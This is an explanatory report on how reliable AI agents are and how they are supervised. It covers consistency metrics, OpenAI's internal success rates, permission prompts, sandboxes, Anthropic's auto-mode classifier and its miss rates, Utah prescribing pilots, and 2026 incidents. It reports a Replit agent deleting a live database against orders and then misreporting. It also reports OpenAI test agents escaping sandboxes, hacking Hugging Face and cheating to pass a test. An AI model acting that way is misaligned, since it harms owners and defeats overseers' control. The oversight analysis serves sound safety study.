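Outcome consistency has a different problem. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of their average, so an agent with accuracy $a$ must have

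$$C_{\text{out}} \ge (2a-1)^2.$$

An agent that fails nearly every task is bound to be consistent, so very low accuracy raises the lowest possible consistency score. That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, which got 12.9% on GAIA. According to the paper's appendix, the metric adjusts for an agent's accuracy, but the corrected formula doesn't.

One way to allow for accuracy is to measure how far an agent's score is above its minimum, as a share of the distance from that minimum to 1:

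$$C' = \frac{C_{\text{out}} - (2a-1)^2}{1-(2a-1)^2}.$$

The steady agent would still score 1 and the erratic agent would score 0.

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| The most accurate agent | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

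Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate agent have the same outcome consistency before the adjustment for accuracy, but the most accurate agent is clearly more consistent after it. Haiku's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 0.24 to 0.07. Small models were therefore found to be more consistent at least partly because they fail so often. On τ-bench, the same adjustment turns the small improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 into a decline from 0.79 to 0.74, though with 26 tasks this could be chance.

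The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy also compares two different scales. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but already had an overall reliability of 0.69, so it had much less room to improve in reliability than in accuracy. The most accurate agent reached 80.0% accuracy and 0.85 reliability. It closed 76% of the gap between the least accurate agent's score and a perfect score in accuracy, and 52% in reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

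Individual metrics support the group's conclusion better than the overall score does, because they don't depend on how the group combined its 12 metrics. GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but it was hardly more consistent, with or without the adjustment, and no better at identifying its own failures.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that raising accuracy is enough only if it becomes perfect, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Below that level, two agents can be equally accurate even though one is steady and the other erratic.

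They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so accuracy is likely to stay well below 100%. That is a good reason for researchers to keep measuring reliability, but it matters less to a company that uses an agent for one fixed job. Airline refunds, for example, don't become harder to process as models improve, so agents may eventually handle them nearly perfectly.

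Rabanser and colleagues estimate in their post that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, 99% accuracy means ten failures a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. If a 99% accurate agent fails only on refunds in foreign currencies, its owner can send those to a person and have almost no failures left. If the ten failures are random, the owner may have to check all 1,000 tasks to find them. Predictable failure is therefore still valuable at 99% accuracy, but the outcome consistency score would barely differ between the two cases, because no agent with that accuracy can score below 0.96.

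The group does not expect agents based on language models to reach those levels on their current path, though it admits it could be wrong. If the trend in the early results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The group considers that unrealistic because it expects the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. The forecast depends heavily on that assumption, which nobody has tested for agents.

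The dashboard's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May 2026, so it can't show whether later models differ. *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a test by the AI data company Toloka, found that GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor at some office workflows. In two-thirds of the cases that got worse, it took an extra action, such as opening a duplicate support ticket, or wrote a wrong value. It almost never failed to find the information it needed. The other 11 upgrades Toloka compared all brought improvements, which favours the view that better models usually become more dependable too. Toloka could not rule out a hidden change in how the provider ran the models between its tests. Even so, the result supports Pan and colleagues' advice to retest an agent whenever its model changes.

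### When inconsistency is useful

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use, and an agent that always followed the same steps might get stuck where a more flexible one would find another route. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can weight each dimension of reliability to suit their purpose, or leave it out.

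The objection is stronger against the metrics for an agent's steps than against outcome consistency, since few people want an agent whose success depends on luck. A writing assistant that produced a different story every time could still get a perfect score for outcome consistency if every story satisfied its user.

Inconsistency can help, however, when the owner can check the work and discard failures before they have any effect. Suppose the steady and erratic agents write code, and a dependable set of tests shows whether each program works. If the owner runs each agent five times and keeps a program that passes, the erratic agent solves 99% of the tasks, while the steady one still solves 60%. Consistency matters more for refunds, where the owner gets only one attempt per customer. If five customers make the same valid claim, the erratic agent will treat all five correctly only 8% of the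 time.

Letting people choose their own weights also makes scores harder to compare. A company selling an agent could leave out the agent's worst dimension and advertise a high reliability score. Buyers can guard against this by choosing the weights before they see any results, much as the group chose its metrics before running the experiments.

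## How often agents succeed on real research work at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents succeed at jobs that its staff give them. Because these jobs are real work, they include the vague requests and broken tools that benchmark designers try to remove. The company published results in September and November 2026. Agents succeeded far more often in October than in March, but they still failed at more than half of the jobs that would take a person two hours or longer.

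### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September report, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work. OpenAI grouped tasks that researchers had given to coding agents by the estimated time a human would take. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also left out points on its graph of success rates that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

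In September, OpenAI did not explain how it estimated the human times or how often the classifier was right. Small classifier errors would noticeably change the measured success rate. If agents succeeded at 40% of tasks and the classifier counted one in ten failures as successes, the measured rate would be 46%.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter more. If OpenAI dropped 30% of tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 32% (if every dropped task was a failure) to 62% (if every one was a success). The dropped tasks probably weren't typical. Judging whether an experiment was worth doing is much harder than checking whether a program runs, so the figures probably favour work with clear outcomes, as METR's older tasks did.

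### Which jobs agents can do

OpenAI reported in November that agents' success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI describes these as tasks that agents complete "on their own".

Success rates varied as much between kinds of work as between March and October. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

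| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates for broader categories of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of the variation, if jobs like monitoring are usually shorter. But success can also differ greatly between kinds of work that take the same time. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A manager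 choosing what to delegate would therefore learn more from the table than from the 46% average.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools may have failed.

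The November figures allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$, and OpenAI's two ranges of task length are just enough to determine them. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. The second is twice the first, so for October

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.65/0.35) - \ln(0.54/0.46)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66.$$

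| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks had been one percentage point higher, the implied 80% horizon would have been 21 minutes, and if it had been one point lower, 12 minutes.

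Naam's adjustment could also have been larger without changing his argument. If one task in ten was impossible, agents succeeded at about 51% and 39% of the possible ones, and the implied 80% horizon rises to 26 minutes. If one in five was, it rises to 44 minutes. Adjusting for impossible tasks makes the comparison with METR fairer, because benchmark designers try to remove them. The unadjusted rate is the better guide for an employer deciding what to delegate, because staff will keep making unclear requests.

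The Google figure is harder to check. Naam took it from a chart that covers only one period, which Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says humans remain involved, though AI is automating some components. Those findings are compatible with a nine-minute horizon but don't confirm it. The two companies may also have counted tasks and successes differently, so the difference between nine and 16 minutes is weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are better.

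Naam compares both figures with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. These predictions are extrapolations, and the longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from a different company. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure.

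He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The table supports this. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 131 days. The implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. If that difference is real, the ability of agents at OpenAI to do longer jobs improved much faster than their reliability on short ones, whereas METR expected the two horizons to grow at similar rates. But the evidence is weak. If the March success rate on the shorter tasks had been one percentage point higher, that month's 80% horizon would also have been 16 minutes, and there would have been no growth.

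### Why the benchmark figures are higher

Much of the gap may arise because METR's testers were new to each project and so took longer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a four-hour METR task would take someone who knew the code between 13 and 48 minutes. OpenAI's 16 minutes is within that range, so familiarity alone could explain the gap between it and METR's longest measured horizon. Naam allows for a tenfold difference due to familiarity, which would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold.

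This explanation works only if OpenAI's time estimates describe its own experienced staff, but the September report mentions only "a human". If that means a competent outsider, familiarity explains none of the gap. OpenAI could check whether the estimates fit its staff by timing staff on a random sample of the delegated jobs.

Vague instructions probably account for some of the rest. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out in *LHAW* that several leading benchmarks for long tasks mostly give agents all the information they need. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, removed details from such tasks and ran agents on the new versions to see which omissions affected the outcome. They published 285 of these tasks. When agents could question a simulated user, models varied widely in how well they recovered the missing information. Some asked too many questions, asked poor ones or misunderstood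 the answers. A researcher at OpenAI who asks an agent for "the usual evaluation" may leave out needed details without noticing, because a colleague would know what that meant.

Staff also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. Suppose that in March staff give agents 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones, and the agents succeed at 50% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones. That makes $40 + 2 = 42$ successes. By October the agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, but staff now delegate 30 routine tasks and 70 hard ones. That makes $21 + 21 = 42$ successes, so the overall success rate is the same even though the agents have become much better at both kinds of work.

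The bias can also go the other way, since people who learn what agents do badly may stop asking them to do it. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may have affected its figures. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the bias, because two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty.

These explanations would make Naam's comparison a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate what a model can do. His practical warning is stronger, because a company that gives an agent a nine-hour job expecting the 80% success rate on a chart is likely to be disappointed, whatever the reason for the gap.

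### Is a corrected success the agent's or the team's?

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. The implications for November's 35% success rate depend on whether it includes tasks that succeeded with human help.

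If the 35% covers only unassisted successes, and these were still less than half of all successes, then agents and staff together were completing more than 70% of the tasks. If it includes assisted successes, agents were completing less than 18% without help. The first reading seems more likely, because OpenAI uses the phrase "on their own" and TechRadar also describes the tasks as completed without human intervention. However, the calculation combines figures from different months and possibly different methods, since Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology between the reports.

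The difference matters to anyone planning a working day. Suppose a job would take a researcher six hours, and it takes half an hour to write the request and check the result. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and the researcher does the job by hand after each failure, the job takes an average of

$$0.5 + 0.65 \times 6 = 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

of the researcher's time. If another half hour of steering raises the success rate to 70%, the average falls to

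$$1 + 0.3 \times 6 = 2.8 \text{ hours}.$$

In this example the researcher saves time either way, but saves twice as much by steering. The calculation assumes that the researcher recognises every failure. TechRadar reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial correction. A researcher who misses one may build the next experiment on it.

Interventions also differ in what they show about the agent. An agent that stops to ask which dataset to use has recognised a gap in its instructions, which is a skill in itself. If it uses the wrong dataset until a researcher reads the log, the researcher has supplied the judgement that saved the task. In both cases the agent must then accept the correction and act on it, so assisted success depends partly on controllability. Summer Yue's inbox agent would have scored badly on controllability. Here control increases the amount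 of work that gets done, as people who consider it part of capability would expect. But the success rate describes the agent and researcher together, and a customer who didn't know enough to make the correction wouldn't achieve it.

People also have less time to steer each agent as they run more of them. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to the iXBT article. Someone with 16 agents can give each of them at most half an hour of attention in an eight-hour day. Agents' total running time reached 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. This figure counts running time, including that of agents working simultaneously, and doesn't show that research output rose by the same amount, as *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains about an earlier figure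 of 3.1.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team that included Stephan Rabanser of the Princeton reliability study gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers without supervision. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They also ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time, and both finished with more than half of their budget for calling AI models unspent. A supervisor could have intervened on the first day, when the agents gave up their most ambitious aims. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written papers.

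The online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* objects to forecasting research progress from what agents can do alone. It argues that people and AI have complementary strengths, and that for now the better way to speed up research is to combine them so that researchers get feedback sooner. OpenAI's staff seem to value this combination. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

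OpenAI's own milestones also allow for human help. In September it said it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the definition doesn't specify how often the system succeeds or how much help it gets. Publishing assisted and unassisted success rates for the same tasks, and the time staff spent steering, would make both clear.

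## How agents are given more freedom to act: coding tools and a prescribing pilot

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's production database, the live data his app depended on. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deletion came during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to alter the software. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change first, and the agent fabricated reports and user data afterwards.

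Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that undoes database changes. Lemkin had a working control, but he seems to have relied on the agent that had just deleted the data to tell him whether a rollback would work.

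Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated the development database from the live one and made rollback safer. Lemkin's code freeze, like Summer Yue's order to her inbox agent, worked only if the model obeyed it. Separate databases protect the live data even if the model disobeys. The owner can also leave the agent alone for longer, because losing a test database does little harm.

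### Asking a person before each action

The simplest way to control a coding agent is to have it ask before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

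Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one request, partway through each session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in attention that psychologists found in people who monitor reliable automation.

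The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They seem to pay more attention when a decision is infrequent and clearly matters.

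Frequent permission requests also encourage people to turn them off, so a control that looks strict can leave many agents unchecked. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. About half of the people who use it from the command line have created standing permissions for some commands, and many of those permissions are broad enough to allow almost anything.

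### Confining the agent to a sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted workspace that limits which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. Within those limits, the agent can work without asking for permission. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, so the agent can do more without supervision. An agent with no network access can't send a company's code to a stranger, so nobody has to watch for that. It also can't install a missing software package from the internet. Someone has to grant any additional access the agent needs, which is why Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance.

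Giving an agent more access weakens the protection a sandbox provides. Claude Code runs shell commands in a built-in sandbox, but its file tools and some other extensions run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and one with permission to edit a project can still damage that project. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures of this kind, some of which occurred through network routes it had deliberately left open. The company still argues for fixed limits on files, networks and the execution environment, rather than relying only on permission requests or on the model behaving safely.

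A sandbox would have protected Lemkin's data only if it had excluded the live database. Much of the work of setting up a sandbox is therefore deciding what the agent can reach.

### Having software approve routine actions

Anthropic's third approach, auto mode, uses another AI model, called a classifier, to decide whether to allow an action. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because developers can usually reverse such edits. The classifier checks most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

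The classifier works in two steps. A quick filter flags any action that might be dangerous, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
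|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic chose to accept more danger in exchange for fewer interruptions. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

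In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better understanding of commands wouldn't fix this, because the difficulty is working out what the user meant.

Anthropic also gave the classifier the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Readers can calculate from the published totals how often the person and the classifier made the same mistake.

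| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Those commands were evidently harder for people to catch as well, so multiplying the two failure rates would overstate the protection.

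Anthropic is measuring its own product here, and it gains if customers let its agents run for longer. Some of its comparisons are also weak because users chose for themselves whether to use auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, but the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but the most active teams may have been the first to adopt it.

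Outside tests have had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety testing company, worked for Anthropic to design attacks against the classifier. Improvements made in response reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions.

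Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Deleting a live database would be one example. Automatic approval therefore frees people from checking routine work but leaves open how to handle the actions that can cause the most damage.

### What people do with experience

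Experienced Claude Code users let it run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

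Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch the dangerous mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Also, people who give up on the product early never join the experienced group, so the average could change even if no individual's habits did.

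At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study can't show that this greater freedom caused the better results, since the models and the product also improved in those months.

Many organisations gave their agents much less freedom at the end of 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Melissa Pan, Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), reports on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68% of the production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. Most teams had chosen simple designs that they could control, which suggests that limits helped them to deploy agents at all. The survey leaves out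 agents that never reached production, so it can't show how many useful projects such limits prevented.

Anthropic's later data cover nearly a million tool calls (individual actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

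People were involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. The tasks that most need judgement may therefore get the least supervision, unless the agent stops to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the study doesn't establish whether it asked at the right moments.

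### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot programme in Utah gives software more freedom in stages, starting with one in which a doctor approves each decision. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York startup, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software rates the acne, chooses a treatment and writes a prescription. Utah normally requires a licensed person to prescribe, but a 2024 law lets the state suspend such rules for a particular company while the company tests a product. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two similar agreements that the state announced on the same day.

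The software can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. These limits form its operating domain, within which doctors check its work less as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | Doctors' review |
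|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, each week, after the software has sent it |
| All later patients | A monthly sample of at least 10% |

The first stage requires approval from two independent doctors, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To leave this stage, a company must show that its software agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and has never missed a hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy that rules out a prescription. If a patient is severely harmed at any stage, a doctor must again review every prescription.

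Nolla reports over 96% agreement in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Its chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The reported rate leaves little margin above 95%. A hundred cases are also too few to measure agreement precisely, since software with a true agreement rate of 93% would still have about a 29% chance of scoring 95% or better. In its general description of these pilots, the state calls for results from "hundreds of cases", which would be a better test.

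Agreement with doctors is also different from safety, because many disagreements are harmless. Suppose doctors find no serious error in the first 500 patients. By the 3/n rule used for driverless cars, the rate of serious errors is then, with 95% confidence, no higher than about

$$\frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%,$$

or one patient in 167. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error. If doctors checked only 10% of later patients, the remaining 2,500 reviews would require 25,000 more patients.

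The monthly samples would also be slow to reveal an uncommon fault. Suppose that Nolla treats 200 patients a month and the software makes a particular mistake with 1% of them. A sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Over six months the chance rises to 70%. Patients may report a bad reaction sooner, but they are less likely to notice that they received a second-best treatment.

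A possible error rate of 0.6% would be alarming for a heart drug, but it is easier to accept for creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The short drug list limits the harm an undetected mistake can do, so it does more than the 500 reviews to make the pilot reasonable. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards expected of doctors. His objection is strongest for diagnosis, since a short list of medicines doesn't help someone whose supposed acne is actually a different disease.

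Utah is stricter where mistakes are more dangerous. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires Legion Health, a company that refills psychiatric medicines, to reach over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

### When review only slows the agent

Nolla's software couldn't legally prescribe anything without the agreement, so even with its restrictions, the agreement let the software do more. Each clean review also counts towards reaching a stage with fewer reviews. Approving Claude Code's permission requests didn't reduce later checks in this way. A user could approve 1,000 harmless commands and still get a request for the next one, unless the user created a standing permission. If nobody uses the results of repeated checks to decide what an agent may do next, the checks slow the agent without giving it more freedom.

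Staged reviews can also take a long time, as they have for Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme. Its AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. At first, the company could leave full review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the agreement to require 250 in each group of medicines. The change slows the process but provides more evidence about each group. If there were ten equal groups, 250 error-free cases in total would include only 25 from each, which would put an upper bound of about 12% on each group's error rate. With 250 error-free cases per group, the bound would be 1.2%.

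Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That is about 257 requests a month. If requests were split equally among ten groups, each group would need nearly ten months to receive 250. A first agreement can last up to 12 months, though the state may extend it twice.

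Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of those referrals (about nine in every 100 requests) overly cautious. They also questioned 9% of the recommended renewals (six or seven in every 100 requests). Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, which would reduce unnecessary referrals but might let through more renewals that a doctor would question.

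Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement with doctors is probably based on a more lenient count than the 91% implied by those figures. When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. A regulator deciding when to relax supervision should consider both figures, because the lower one shows how often a single doctor would have wanted more information.

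The delay harms patients if easier renewals help them keep taking their medicines, but Utah couldn't yet say how much. About three months after the launch, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later stages.

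## Pauses in training and testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to tighten their supervision because agents they were training or testing had reached external computer systems without permission. OpenAI twice paused training of some of its most capable models and cancelled the release of another. Most public information about these events comes from the companies themselves.

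### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws so that it can choose suitable safeguards before release. The models are supposed to work in sandboxes with no internet connection, but in July agents in one of these tests escaped. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, exchanged messages without authorisation, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

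The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so many continued for days without improving their scores. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, saw this as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. Whatever its motive, an agent that breaks into other companies' computers when it gets stuck is unfit to work unsupervised.

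OpenAI missed several warnings. Staff noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage on July 5 did not understand how significant these signs were. The security team rebuilt the affected service, an internal store of software packages, and let testing resume. By July 8, agents were using the rebuilt service to reach the internet again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI then began shutting down the test runs and paused research runs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with possible internet access.

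The test had run without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its August monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had revised that system after the incident, so the finding may overstate what the company could have caught in July.

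### The August pause and the delay to Astra

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and monitor more of its training. Its largest planned run remained on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

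OpenAI also delayed Astra, a new model that had no part in the break-in. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI told the US government that it would delay the release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first for a limited set of organisations (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The original release date was never clear, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay lasted.

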